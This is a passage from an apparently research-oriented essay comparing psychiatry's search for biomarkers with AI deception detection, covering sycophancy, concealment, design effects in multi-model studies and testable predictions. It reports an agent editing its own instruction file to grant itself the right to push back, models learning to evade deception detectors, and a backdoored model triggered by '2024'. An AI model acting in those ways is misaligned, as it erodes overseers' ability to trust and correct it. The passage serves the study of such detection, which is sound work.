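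"Deception", like "depression", may also be a label that covers several different things. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared ordinary falsehoods with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Chat models represented the two less similarly than the models they were built from, which had only learned to predict text. A detector for one may therefore need to be rebuilt for the other.

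Some dispositions also depend on things outside the model. Jeong describes an AI agent whose behaviour depended partly on a text file of instructions. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent itself made 12 of the changes. It deleted a description of itself as "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. Its weights never changed, so a scan of the weights alone would have missed these changes. Wakefield objects to RDoC on the same grounds, because a brain scan can't show that one of two similar patients has just been widowed.

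### Changing the target without changing the outcome

Aticaprant changed activity in a reward circuit but did little for depression in the larger trials. AI researchers can also wrongly assume that changing an internal measurement will change behaviour, but they can discover the error much sooner because they can rerun the behavioural tests immediately.

The problem gets worse if developers train a model until a deception detector stops flagging it. The model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the detector misses. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to encode information in forms that resist analysis. Developers who want to keep a detector as a check on the model should therefore avoid training against it.

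### Concealment

Most patients want help, although they sometimes hide their symptoms. A model may have been rewarded in training for seeming well behaved, so its answers are less trustworthy than a patient's. In Winter's study of depression, cheap questionnaires outperformed brain scans. Questionnaires would be much less useful if respondents had a reason to deceive the researcher and knew which answers the researcher wanted.

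This difference is the best reason to think internal evidence matters more in AI than it has in psychiatry. Syphilis tests were especially useful in patients who denied being infected, but doctors had first checked the tests on many patients with typical paresis. AI researchers lack a similar set of clear cases, so concealment makes a good internal test more valuable and harder to check.

### How many models a claim needs

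AI researchers can collect enormous samples cheaply, which seems to spare them psychiatry's problem with small studies. Whether it does depends on what they want to claim. Suppose a team gives 500 prompts to each of 20 models and records whether each answer is deceptive. That makes 10,000 observations, but answers from one model tend to resemble each other. If the correlation within a model is 0.3, meaning that 30% of the variation lies between models, a standard formula gives the cost of this resemblance:

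design effect = 1 + (prompts per model − 1) × correlation within a model

The design effect here is 1 + 499 × 0.3, or 150.7. Dividing 10,000 by 150.7 gives about 66, so for a claim about models in general, the 10,000 observations are equivalent to about 66 independent ones. If 10% of the answers were deceptive, a researcher who ignored the design effect would report a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The correct margin is about 7 points, so the rate for models in general could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%.

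Adding more prompts would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the 20 models could not provide more information than 67 independent observations (20 / 0.3). Giving 100 prompts to each of 100 models would also produce 10,000 observations, but these would be equivalent to about 326 independent ones. Even 326 is optimistic, because the formula treats the models as a random sample, and models from one developer often share training data and methods.

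The problem doesn't affect claims about a single model. If a developer wants to know only how often its own model deceives people on a certain kind of prompt, differences between models don't matter, and 500 independent prompts provide 500 independent observations. If the model deceives people on 10% of them, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Most release decisions concern a single model, so this is an advantage over psychiatry, where researchers usually have to generalise from a sample of patients to new patients.

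This advantage is easy to lose. If the 500 prompts are 50 variations on each of 10 scenarios, and answers within a scenario also correlate at 0.3, they provide only about as much information as 32 independent prompts. The prompts also have to resemble real use, and the result may stop applying once the developer updates the model. If the developer relies on a lie detector that it checked on 20 earlier models, it is again making a claim about models in general when it says the detector will work on the next one.

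### Predictions that could fail

If the comparison with psychiatry is sound, internal tests should succeed first for narrow dispositions with one strong cause, as biological tests did for paresis and narcolepsy. One such disposition is that of the model that inserted vulnerabilities when it saw "2024". A general tendency to deceive probably has many causes, as depression does. This prediction would be wrong if a single internal score, with its threshold fixed in advance, reliably detected unfamiliar kinds of lies in unfamiliar models, while tests for planted triggers and other narrow dispositions did worse.

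Detectors trained on behavioural labels should also lose accuracy on new model families. *Rift* (2026) provides evidence against this. Activations from different families aren't directly comparable, so the study described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared examples. A probe built on Qwen models then detected deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, without training on either. The results were mixed when the researchers removed differences in prompt length between honest and dishonest cases, so the probe may have relied partly on length. The prediction would be wrong if a detector with a fixed threshold kept nearly all its accuracy in several new families, on lies the models hadn't been instructed to tell.

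The aticaprant trials suggest that training a model against an internal detector will reduce the detector's readings more than it reduces deception. To test this, researchers would need a second measure of deception not used in the training, such as behaviour in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. If deception fell at least as much as the readings in several models, the prediction would be wrong.

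The psychiatric record also suggests that internal measurements will improve safety judgements when added to good behavioural tests, but will not replace those tests. *The Geometry of Lies* describes a lie-detection competition with one track that let entrants look inside the models. The paper reports that the winning entry in that track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Developers could test the prediction by recording both kinds of evidence before each release and comparing them with later incidents. The prediction would fail if internal measurements alone forecast those incidents better than behavioural tests did, or if adding them to the behavioural tests did not improve the forecasts.
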